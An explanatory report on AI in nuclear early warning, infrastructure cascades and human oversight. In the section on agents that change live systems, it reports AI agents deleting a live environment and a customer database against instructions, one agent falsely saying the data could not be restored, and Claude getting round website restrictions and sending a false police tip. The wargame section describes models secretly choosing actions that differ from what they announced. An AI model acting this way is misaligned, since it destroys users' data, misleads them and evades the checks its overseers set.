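On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet strike. Data from a training tape had got into the live system. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not on board. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, learned that the stations had detected nothing, and dismissed the alarm within minutes.

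On 3 June 1980, screens at US command posts again showed incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers became suspicious because the numbers kept changing and screens at different command posts showed different attacks, and the sensors themselves showed nothing. A communications computer constantly sent test messages with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and a faulty 46-cent chip had changed some of the zeros to twos. The same fault caused another alarm three days later.

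On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one US missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. Ground radars had detected nothing, although it was too early for them to detect much. They still showed no missiles minutes later, which confirmed that he was right. The satellite system had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile launches.

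On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket off Norway that looked like a missile from a US submarine. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. The alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin, whose aides activated the briefcase used to authorise a launch. After several minutes of tracking, the operators could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Analysts still disagree about how close Yeltsin came to a decision.

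In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the fault lay between the sensors and the screens, and officers checked the warnings by asking the sensor stations what they had detected. Software that merges data from many sensors would also sit between the sensors and the screens. If AI took over this work and the armed forces cut the staff who can read the original signals, officers could lose the check that worked both times.

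Petrov's case is harder to interpret. He used a fact about how countries fight wars that was not in the satellite data, and a model trained to recognise missile exhaust would not have used it. But a modern image model trained on enough examples of sunlit clouds might have rejected the signal before it reached him.

Four good outcomes are also weak evidence that people will catch the next error. If officers had a 20% chance of missing each error, they would still catch all four about 41% of the time.

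### How much an alarm should convince anyone

Attacks are so rare that most alarms from even an excellent sensor will be false. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million. Suppose also that a sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years.

In a million days, there would be about one real attack, which the sensor would almost certainly detect, and about 100 false alarms. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore:

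0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 100) ≈ 1%

Now add a second sensor that is just as good and completely independent. Both would detect a real attack about 98% of the time. Both would give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days, or 0.01 times in a million. If both report an attack, the chance that it is real is:

0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.01) ≈ 99%

That improvement depends on the two sensors' false alarms being independent. Suppose the same AI software processes both signals and makes the second sensor repeat 10% of the first one's false alarms. There would then be 10 double false alarms in a million days instead of 0.01, and the chance that a double alarm is real would drop to about 9%. Even if the second sensor repeated only 1% of them, the chance would be about 50%.

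| What officers see | False alarms of this kind in a million days | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor reports an attack | 100 | 1% |
| Two independent sensors agree | 0.01 | 99% |
| Two sensors agree, but share 10% of false alarms | 10 | 9% |
| As above, but AI makes each sensor's false alarms ten times rarer | 1 | 50% |

In the last row, AI has made each sensor much more accurate, but agreement between them is much weaker evidence than agreement between the older, independent pair. Testing each sensor separately would show only the improvement.

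Sensors can share errors without anyone intending it. Suppose a satellite reports a launch, and the software that merges the data makes the radar search that part of the sky more sensitively. The radar now reports a faint echo from space debris that it would normally ignore. Officers see detections from two sensors, although the radar would have reported nothing without the satellite's report. This is a common-cause failure, and a leader who had learned to trust alarms from two sensors would be wrong to trust this one.

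The false-alarm rate in the example is also low by historical standards. US senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported in 1980 that in 18 months the warning system had produced 147 false alarms serious enough for officers to evaluate as possible attacks. Four of them put bomber or missile crews on higher alert.

The base rate is the least reliable number because nobody can measure it. No country has ever launched a nuclear missile at another, so the 99% detection rate also rests on simulations and test launches. In a severe crisis, a president might think the chance of attack that day was one in 1,000. A single alarm from the same sensor would then look about 91% likely to be real. If the president had overestimated the danger, that figure would be too high, and nothing in the alarm would reveal the error. The officers and leaders involved in 1983 and 1995 were not in a war or an acute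 crisis with the other side, although US-Soviet relations were very bad in 1983.

### What is known about AI in these systems

Governments publish very little about AI in nuclear early warning. US Strategic Command, which controls US nuclear forces, has said the most. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) reports that Strategic Command's commander told a House committee in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped it interpret vast amounts of data. But Strategic Command also plans operations, maintains equipment and moves supplies, so this testimony does not establish that AI helps decide whether an apparent missile launch is real.

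The Pentagon also plans to link its nuclear and conventional command systems more closely, according to Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, a US group that campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons. This could bring AI into nuclear decisions indirectly. A president would want reports on enemy submarines and aircraft as well as missiles, and AI might have sorted those reports before they reached the nuclear command system. The public does not know which AI models the United States uses in missile warning, if any, how often they are wrong, or whether its satellite and radar data pass through the same software.

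Russia publishes even less. It inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system that can pass on launch orders if an attack kills the country's leaders, and Russian officers have said it still works. Former Soviet officers have described it as a combination of sensors, preset rules and a duty crew in a bunker, with no AI. No reliable public account shows whether Russia has since added AI to Perimeter or to its early warning network.

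China has built warning satellites and large radars, and Chinese military researchers write about using AI for decision support. Their writing shows interest in AI, but not that China's nuclear forces use it. China keeps the design of its warning system secret, including how much of the assessment is done by software and how a warning would reach its leaders.

### How language models behave in simulated crises

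A language model would be more useful near the end of the warning chain than at the beginning. It could summarise reports for the president or draft a list of responses. Researchers have tested what models recommend in simulated crises, but not in a realistic simulation of early warning.

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment in 2024. In each run, one AI model controlled eight invented countries, choosing their actions from 27 kinds over 14 simulated days. Most of the five models tested escalated, often suddenly and without a clear pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now obsolete, but tests of newer ones have not settled whether AI models tend to escalate.

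In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one they had announced. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

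| Model | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use or beyond | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

The middle column may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons, because some of the options beyond tactical use were threats. The last column represents only three cases. Gemini chose all-out war in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, and a random accident built into the game raised it to all-out war.

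The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender. Opponents reduced their own escalation after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks.

The effect of deadlines is the most relevant result for early warning. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 typically went no further than nuclear posturing. When it had to win by a fixed turn, it crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in every game. Payne points out that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other details of those scenarios could explain some of the change. Still, GPT-5.2 would have seemed very cautious if it had been tested only in games without a deadline.

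Occasionally, the game replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this was unintended. These accidents were the closest thing in the experiment to a false alarm, and they happened in 86% of games. Some models then tried to exploit their own accidents, reasoning that the opponent would now think they were more reckless than they really were.

These results are a poor guide to how often an AI adviser would recommend nuclear war. The models played leaders with assigned personalities, and each game ended with a winner. Conceding territory moved a model closer to defeat, and no real people could die. Twenty-one games are also too few to estimate rare events precisely.

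A much larger test found far less nuclear use. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They asked eight models to recommend an action to a named country, asked each question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models could choose no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force.

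The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear choices were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended actual nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

The difference between 1.9% and Payne's figures comes partly from the number of decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons at each turn would use them at least once in about 28% of games that long. The competitive format of Payne's games probably helps to explain the large gap that remains. Jensen and colleagues also limited the models to fixed multiple-choice answers, a restriction no president's adviser would have.

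The most worrying finding is that all five answers were the same for only 43% of the escalation questions, so two officers could put the same question to the same model and bring the president different advice. Seven of the eight models also chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That might reflect a real difference in strategy, or just what people have written about North Korea.

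Jensen and colleagues also describe work by Touchent, who found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. A military that tested a model in one language could therefore get quite different advice from it in another.

### Would leaders have more time or less?

One argument for using AI in early warning is the amount of data involved. Jack Higgins, writing for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in 2025, argued that AI could find patterns in satellite and sensor data faster than people can and improve the detection of attacks, but he also warned of serious risks. CSET reported that some participants at a July 2026 meeting of Nobel laureates discussed how AI could help prevent nuclear war by supporting human decisions.

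The past false alarms make this plausible. Software could have matched the Norwegian rocket to its launch notice in seconds, with little need for AI. A model could also learn to recognise reflections, meteors and faulty sensors. In the example above, if it cut one sensor's false alarms by 90% without missing more attacks, the chance that an alarm from that sensor was real would rise from 1% to 9%.

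Faster assessment could also give the president more time to decide. If AI cut the assessment from three minutes to one, the president would have two more minutes, which would matter most if ground radars could confirm or contradict the satellites in that time. But commanders might use the two minutes to prepare more options, or their rivals might build faster missiles. Planners could also decide that a president who gets information sooner can decide sooner.

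Speakers at a forum before a UN conference warned that AI could leave leaders with less time to consider their options and defuse a crisis (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). The Federation of American Scientists also warns, in *Converging Risks* (2026), that AI may leave less time to respond across several areas of security and make failures harder to address.

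Kimball also worries about false certainty. He cites Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's AI centre, who warned that leaders could become too confident in a single picture that AI assembles from many sources. A tired officer might express doubt, but a display showing "attack: 97%" looks like a measurement even if the situation is unlike anything in the model's training data. Automation bias would make the number harder to question, especially with only minutes left.

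AI outside the warning system could also put leaders under more pressure. If a country believed its rival could use AI to track its mobile missiles and submarines, it would be less confident that they would survive an attack. It might then plan to launch earlier, or strike first in a crisis. This could happen even if the tracking did not work well, because the country would be reacting to what it feared the rival could do.

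Both sides could be right about different uses. A tool that looks for reasons to doubt an alarm, and leaves the original sensor data available, would probably make a mistaken war less likely. A tool that combines every sensor into one score and then suggests targets seems much more dangerous, even if it is more accurate on average. The main objection to the first kind is that it could dismiss a real attack. But as long as a country's submarines can retaliate later, doubting a real attack for a few minutes would usually be less disastrous than believing a false one. Countries whose weapons are easier to destroy have more reason to disagree.

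### What governments have promised

All of the nine nuclear-armed countries except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects these commitments, which vary a lot in wording.

| Who | Date | What people should control |
|---|---|---|
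| United States, Britain and France | August 2022 | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| United States and China | November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| US Congress | December 2024 | Execution of the president's decisions on nuclear use |
| Russia | 2026 | A "decisive role" for people in the field of nuclear weapons |

The promise by the three Western countries is the most relevant to early warning because it covers the information behind a decision. The US-China statement, agreed by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, covers only the decision. China went somewhat further in a November 2025 policy paper, which said that all relevant weapons systems should be under human control. India and Pakistan have expressed general support for human control.

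The US promise has survived a change of president. The Biden administration included it in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the main public statement of US nuclear policy. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* reports that the Pentagon does not plan a new review and considers the one from 2018 good enough. That left some doubt about whether promises made in 2022 still held. But in May 2026, the Trump administration said it would keep a person "in the loop" in all cases, for informing and executing the president's decisions.

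US law offers only limited protection against a mistaken launch. Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 declares it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out the president's nuclear decisions. A crew turning its launch keys would satisfy that principle even if the president had acted on a false alarm from an AI system.

The broadest text is the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, 2025). It demands human control and oversight of entire nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urges nuclear-armed countries to publish policies under which AI cannot start a decision to use nuclear weapons by itself. The resolution is not legally binding.

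No nuclear-armed country voted for the draft resolution. In committee, 118 countries supported it, nine opposed it and 44 abstained, according to the United Nations. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* lists China, India and Pakistan among those that abstained. Three of the countries that voted against it had already promised human control over both information and decisions, which is similar to what the resolution demanded.

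The countries that opposed the resolution do not necessarily intend to give AI control. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States also voted against a separate resolution on military AI in general, arguing that it risked leading to centralised global control of the technology. Governments may also be unwilling to discuss how their command systems work.

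At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nine nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control. The nine had boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

The biggest gap is that countries have not agreed on what "human in the loop" means. They have not agreed on limits for AI in nuclear operations either, and the Arms Control Association knows of no active talks between the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice. The Pentagon's 2012 definition was written for weapons that need a person to select and authorise their targets, not for software that tells that person what is happening. An officer who approves an AI summary without seeing the sensor data is in the loop, and so is a president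 who chooses from three options that AI has selected.

Kimball wants more specific rules, under which countries would keep early-warning AI physically disconnected from launch systems and ban AI from selecting nuclear targets. Disconnecting the systems would stop software from launching missiles directly, but it would not stop a false warning from persuading a president to launch them. To prevent that, officers would also need a second source of information that does not pass through the same AI, and none of the national promises requires one.

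## Can one failure spread across several sectors?

Failures already spread between sectors fairly often, either because one sector needs something that another provides, such as electricity, or because several rely on the same supplier. The large cases so far began with ordinary faults, not with a wrong decision by an AI system. But AI adds to both kinds of dependence, because hospitals, banks and utilities increasingly need distant data centres, and many of them use the same few models.

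### When one sector needs another

Almost everything needs electricity, but services differ in how long they can go without the grid. These are rough typical figures:

| Service | Backup | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Diesel generators | A day to several days |
| Data centre | Batteries, then diesel generators | Minutes, then a day or more |
| Mobile phone mast | Batteries, if any | Up to a few hours |
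| Card payments in a shop | Often none | Fail at once |

After rising voltage brought down the Spanish and Portuguese grids in April 2025, some effects on other sectors took hours to build up. Trains stopped immediately, and rescuers evacuated about 35,000 passengers. Hospitals ran on generators and postponed routine operations. Phone networks ran on batteries for a while, then gradually lost service. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, saw Spanish internet traffic drop by about 60% at first and by about 80% within five hours. Remote settlements in Greenland lost phone and internet service because their satellite link depended on equipment in Spain.

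The grid needs telecommunications too. Operators use them to read distant sensors and switch equipment in substations, and repair crews need them to talk to the control room. Grid companies usually have private networks with their own batteries, so losing the public phone network doesn't necessarily prevent a restart, but those batteries also run down. AI and infrastructure depend on each other in the same way. Pendleton and colleagues note that AI needs data centres, power, water and telecommunications, and increasingly helps to run some of them.

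A hospital can therefore lose a tool even when its own power stays on. In October 2026, an underground cable fault cut the main power supply to one of Google's data centres in London. Haranas (2026) explains in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* that a misconfigured controller contributed to the outage because it did not check both the voltage and the position of a circuit breaker. Google's services had problems for about six hours, which affected banks, courts and hospitals. This was not an AI error. The hospitals' own generators could not help because the power had failed at Google's data centre.

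### Driverless cars at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at the dark junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service.

Waymo's cars are designed to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car sometimes sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars stood still while they waited for a response.

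Suppose ten workers answer requests for help from cars, and each can handle two a minute, for a total of 20. On a normal day five requests arrive each minute, so nobody waits long. In a blackout 30 arrive each minute, so the backlog grows by ten a minute. After an hour 600 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait half an hour. Any fallback that relies on people can be overwhelmed in this way if its designers sized it for ordinary days, when the AI rarely needs help in many places at once.

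### The mathematics of linked networks

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, published in *Nature* in 2010 by Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues, sets out the best-known theory of failures that pass between networks. It models two networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each node in one network depends on one node in the other, and if either fails, both do. A node also fails if it loses its connection to the main cluster of its own network.

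Suppose some power stations fail at random. The computers that depend on them fail, which breaks the computer network into pieces. Computers outside the largest piece stop working, so the power stations that depend on them fail, which breaks up the power network further. This repeats until no more failures follow or nothing is left working.

A single network with randomly placed links, averaging *k* per node, keeps a large working cluster as long as more than 1/*k* of its nodes survive the initial failure. A linked pair of such networks needs more than about 2.46/*k* to survive. If *k* is 4, a single network can lose up to 75% of its nodes before the cluster disappears, but the linked pair collapses after an initial loss of about 39%.

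The linked pair also collapses more abruptly. In the single network, the working cluster shrinks smoothly to nothing. In the linked pair, about 31% of the nodes are still working just before the threshold, and a slightly larger initial failure leaves almost none. An operator who judged the danger by how well the system had survived smaller failures would get little warning.

These thresholds don't apply directly to real infrastructure. In the model, no node has a battery, a generator or a second supplier, and some of the same researchers later found that the sudden collapse disappears if few enough nodes depend on the other network. The model also counts connections without accounting for the physical laws that electricity follows, and a real power station can often keep running without its usual data link. In 2017, Korkali and colleagues used a more realistic model of power flow and found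 that connecting a grid to a communications network could make the grid safer, because operators could use the data to stop a cascade.

Buldyrev and colleagues illustrated their model with the 2003 Italian blackout, but investigators attributed it mainly to overloaded power lines from Switzerland. The model is still good evidence that systems that depend on each other can collapse suddenly, but it is a poor guide to how likely such a collapse is in any particular country.

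### One supplier, many sectors

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. On 19 July 2024 it sent out an update that made the software try to read a 21st item of data when only 20 were available, which crashed the whole computer. This was an ordinary programming fault, not an AI error. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft. Many crashed again each time they restarted, so staff had to repair them by hand.

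The failure affected fewer than 1% of Windows computers, but many of them belonged to airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency call centres. It reached all these organisations within about an hour, without having to spread from one to another.

Researchers at the University of California San Diego had been scanning hospital services visible from the internet, which let them measure the effect on US hospitals. Their study, published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025, found disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%). Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 were directly involved in patient care, such as access to health records. Most came back within six hours.

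CrowdStrike called the study "junk science" because the researchers had not checked whether each hospital used its software. It also pointed out that a separate Microsoft outage had happened at about the same time. These are reasonable objections to the exact figure, but the timing makes it hard to believe that CrowdStrike caused only a small part of the disruption. The figure may also miss some disruption, because the scans could not detect failures on hospitals' internal systems. The study did not measure whether any patients were harmed.

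Organisations may not know which suppliers they share. In February 2026, a clean-up program at Cloudflare treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything and withdrew about 1,100 blocks of internet addresses. Haranas reports that some affected customers might not have recognised Cloudflare as the cause.

AI suppliers also have outages, and the same list includes several that affected Anthropic's Claude in August. An outage is obvious to everyone who uses the service, unlike the faulty triage update in the 500-hospital example.

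### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Using models from different companies would protect better if the models failed on different questions. Elliot Kim and colleagues tested this on more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four options, random mistakes would match a third of the time.

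Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes. But the larger, more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. Likely reasons include overlapping training data and similar training methods. Some questions are also misleading, and people might choose the same wrong answer.

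Suppose a utility asks one model to diagnose a fault and a second model, from another company, to check the answer. If the rate Kim and colleagues measured applies, the two models will agree in about 60% of the cases where both are wrong, and the engineer will take this as confirmation. The figure could be quite different in a control room, because the models in these studies are now old and exam questions are very different from fault diagnosis. An operator would have to measure the rate on its own cases.

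### What shared failures do to a backup

Engineers have a simple method for estimating the effect of a common-cause failure. Suppose a safety system has two channels, either of which can do the job, and each fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both fail together with probability:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or once in a million

Now suppose 10% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both. The shared causes occur with probability 0.0001, and the remaining failures can still coincide by chance:

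0.0001 + (0.0009 × 0.0009) ≈ 0.0001, or about once in 10,000

The backup is now about 100 times less effective, and testing each channel separately would not reveal this, as with the missile-warning sensors. If operators across a country needed such systems 100,000 times a year, they could expect both channels to fail together about once every ten years in the first case and about ten times a year in the second.

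| Arrangement | All channels fail together |
|---|---|
| Two channels, independent | Once in 1,000,000 |
| Two channels, 10% of failures shared | Once in about 10,000 |
| Three channels, 10% of failures shared by all | Once in about 10,000 |
| Two channels, each ten times more reliable, 10% shared | Once in about 100,000 |
| Two channels, 1% of failures shared | Once in about 91,000 |

A third channel adds almost no reliability if it has the same weakness as the first two. Reducing the share of failures that affect both channels at once from 10% to 1% helps nearly as much as making each channel ten times more reliable, and it may well be cheaper.

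The 10% is an assumption. Engineers often use values between 1% and 10% for hardware, based on decades of failure records, but there is no comparable record for pairs of AI models. The 60% figure measures how often models choose the same wrong answer once both have failed, so it can't be used to estimate how often both fail. Still, the research on correlated errors suggests that 10% could be too low for two language models that learned from much of the same text.

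### AI agents that can change live systems

Any program with permission to change a shared system can break it for all its users, and companies now give AI agents this permission. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, an AI coding tool, had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, in December 2025. According to the newspaper's sources, engineers let Kiro make changes, and it decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

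Amazon denied that AI was to blame. It called the cause "user error", saying that an engineer had broader permissions than intended and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It also said that the interruption affected only the service customers use to track their spending, and only in one region. Amazon then added further safeguards, including a requirement that a colleague review any request for access to live systems.

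The two accounts mostly fit together, since an agent could have chosen a destructive action and a person could have given it the permissions to carry it out. Amazon is right that tighter permissions would have stopped the agent. But an experienced engineer with the same permissions would probably have hesitated before deleting a live system, so "user error" leaves out part of the explanation. The damage was small on either account.

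In July 2025, an AI agent from Replit, a coding company, deleted a customer's live database although the customer had told it to make no changes. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data.

Failures by AI agents can also affect organisations that never chose to use them. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, described how Claude had acted on real websites while staff were testing it or using it for their own work. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Usually, the model had met a restriction and tried to get round it. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, whose system marked it as spam.

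Anthropic considered the effects minimal and cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations. The tip itself is less worrying than how long it took anyone to detect it and tell the police. Fortune reported that this took two months and that the police called the delay "unacceptable".

### What caused the outages of November 2026?

Within a week in November 2026, Americans lost access to email, flights and bank accounts, and many people suspected AI. US officials ruled out cyberattacks, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*. The causes given so far differ from case to case:

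| Date | What failed | Cause given | Evidence that AI played a part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft email and other services | Hidden Windows defect, exposed by heavy load | None |
| 13 November | US air traffic network | Incompatible routers | None |
| 16 November | Payments at JPMorgan Chase | Internal software bug | Indirect at most |
| 17 November | A classified network at the US National Security Agency (NSA) | Botched security patch, according to a senator's office | Indirect at most |

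The Microsoft failure is the best documented. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces it to a defect that made servers stop responding under heavy load. Maintenance had reduced capacity, Microsoft had moved Teams traffic onto the same servers, and North American demand was at its peak. The servers should have coped with all three together. *We Now Know What Really Caused Microsoft's Massive November Outage* (Greenbaum, 2026) reports that the defect did not appear in tests, partly because the test computers were less powerful than the newer servers.

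Microsoft's fallback software then spread the failure by automatically moving traffic from servers that stopped responding to the others. If ten servers are each running at 75% of capacity and three fail, the remaining seven have to run at 107% of capacity. CircleID's *How Microsoft’s Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe* reports that more than 80% of the affected gateway servers eventually stopped responding, and that email traffic fell by 84% within an hour. Users' devices kept trying to reconnect, which threatened to overwhelm servers as they came back. Traffic began to recover only after nearly 18 hours.

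The next day, trouble on the air traffic network spread across 17 of the 22 US centres that guide aircraft between airports, and the government stopped departures nationwide for nearly five hours. The disruption affected more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days, according to *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (The Straits Times, 2026). Routers had flooded the network with messages. L3Harris (2026), the contractor that runs the network, said that two types of router were incompatible and that a recent change from copper to fibre on one circuit had made the problem worse. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which made one of the devices, said its equipment had worked exactly as configured (Burke, 2026, *L3Harris Technologies*). The companies disagree about which supplier is responsible, but neither account involves AI.

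There is better evidence that AI played an indirect part in the failures at the banks and the NSA. AI models have recently found thousands of security flaws in software, and organisations are rushing to fix them before attackers can use them. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, according to Senator Mark Warner's office, badly implemented patches were linked to both the NSA outage and the banking outages. *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reports that the chief executive also blamed rapid security patching prompted by AI. His bank had 3,000 staff working on such fixes and had hired 1,000 contractors to help.

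These explanations come from executives and politicians and lack the technical detail that Microsoft provided. A bank might also rather blame a flood of AI discoveries than its own testing. Even if the explanations are right, people applied the patches, and no public evidence indicates that an AI system took a wrong action. *Trust, but prepare* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) calls unintended consequences of AI the most likely answer for the whole series, but it attributes the air traffic failure to new cables in an old network.

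The outages may also have looked more connected than they were. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports that Downdetector, a website where people report service problems, received nearly 6 million US reports that week, the most in a year. But the previous 30 days had included only three major outages, compared with a typical five.

If patching did cause some of the failures, the common cause would be an unusual one: the banks and the NSA rushed to install fixes at the same time because new AI models had exposed flaws in old software. This could happen even if they shared no faulty product and didn't let AI run anything. Waiting for full tests would also be risky, since attackers can find the same flaws. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update, though he hopes the number of fixes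 will peak and then fall as companies repair the underlying problems.

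## Will human operators catch the error?

In hospitals, grid control rooms and command posts, AI mostly advises a person, and its owners count on that person to catch its mistakes. Experiments show that people catch some mistakes, miss many others and reject a lot of good advice. How well they do depends heavily on their working conditions.

### What a person needs

To be a real safeguard, a reviewer needs:

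- time to check the output before it takes effect
- information that did not come through the same machine
- the skill to do the task without the machine
- authority to refuse, without fear of punishment if the refusal turns out to be wrong
- a workload light enough that doubting one output doesn't mean neglecting ten others.

Operators can miss an error if even one of the five conditions fails. FirstEnergy's operators had about an hour to act in 2003, but they didn't know they needed to because their alarms had gone silent. Stanislav Petrov had only minutes in 1983, but he could draw on knowledge that was not in the satellite data. If each condition held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59% of the time.

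The time available varies enormously, both between sectors and within them:

| Sector | Time to catch an error | A possible independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage | Minutes to a few hours | Examine the patient again |
| Power grid | About an hour in Ohio in 2003, about 30 seconds in Spain in 2025 | Run a conventional simulation, or phone a neighbouring operator |
| Trading | A few minutes in the 2010 crash, 45 minutes at Knight Capital | Compare the firm's orders with what its customers asked for |
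| Nuclear warning | Perhaps 5 to 10 minutes for a president | Ask the radar and satellite stations directly |

Even when operators have longer to respond, a heavy workload can leave them little time for each decision. An operator who approves 200 actions an hour has 18 seconds for each. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the operator will see a dangerous one about every five hours, and it will look much like the rest.

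### Doctors who follow wrong advice

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The researchers had actually prepared the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results:

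| Radiologists | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group misjudged most of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. A real product should make far fewer errors than 12 in 40, but each error might not be easier to catch, because a radiologist could see hundreds of correct suggestions before the first bad one.

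Doctors have made similar mistakes with language models, even after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. The gap was 11.6 percentage points, or 14 after statistical adjustment.

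That average understates the effect of a wrong answer, because half of the recommendations were sound. If the three faulty cases caused the whole drop, the doctors lost about 28 points on each. Some doctors also never looked at the advice, as only about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The trial couldn't test whether bad AI advice is worse than none, because every doctor in it had access to AI. A simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals did test this. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI advice.

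*Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients got drugs they didn't need as a result.

### Errors that look normal

Some mistakes are much easier to spot than others. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in a children's emergency department, which researchers posted on the preprint server medRxiv in October. The researchers compared 59 discharge documents that staff prepared in the usual way with 58 that a language model drafted and doctors then reviewed.

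The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 statements that the model had added without support in the patient's record, but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly. A doctor who has just seen a child will probably notice an invented symptom, but a wrong expansion is harder to see. "MS", for example, can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulphate, and all three look normal in a medical document.

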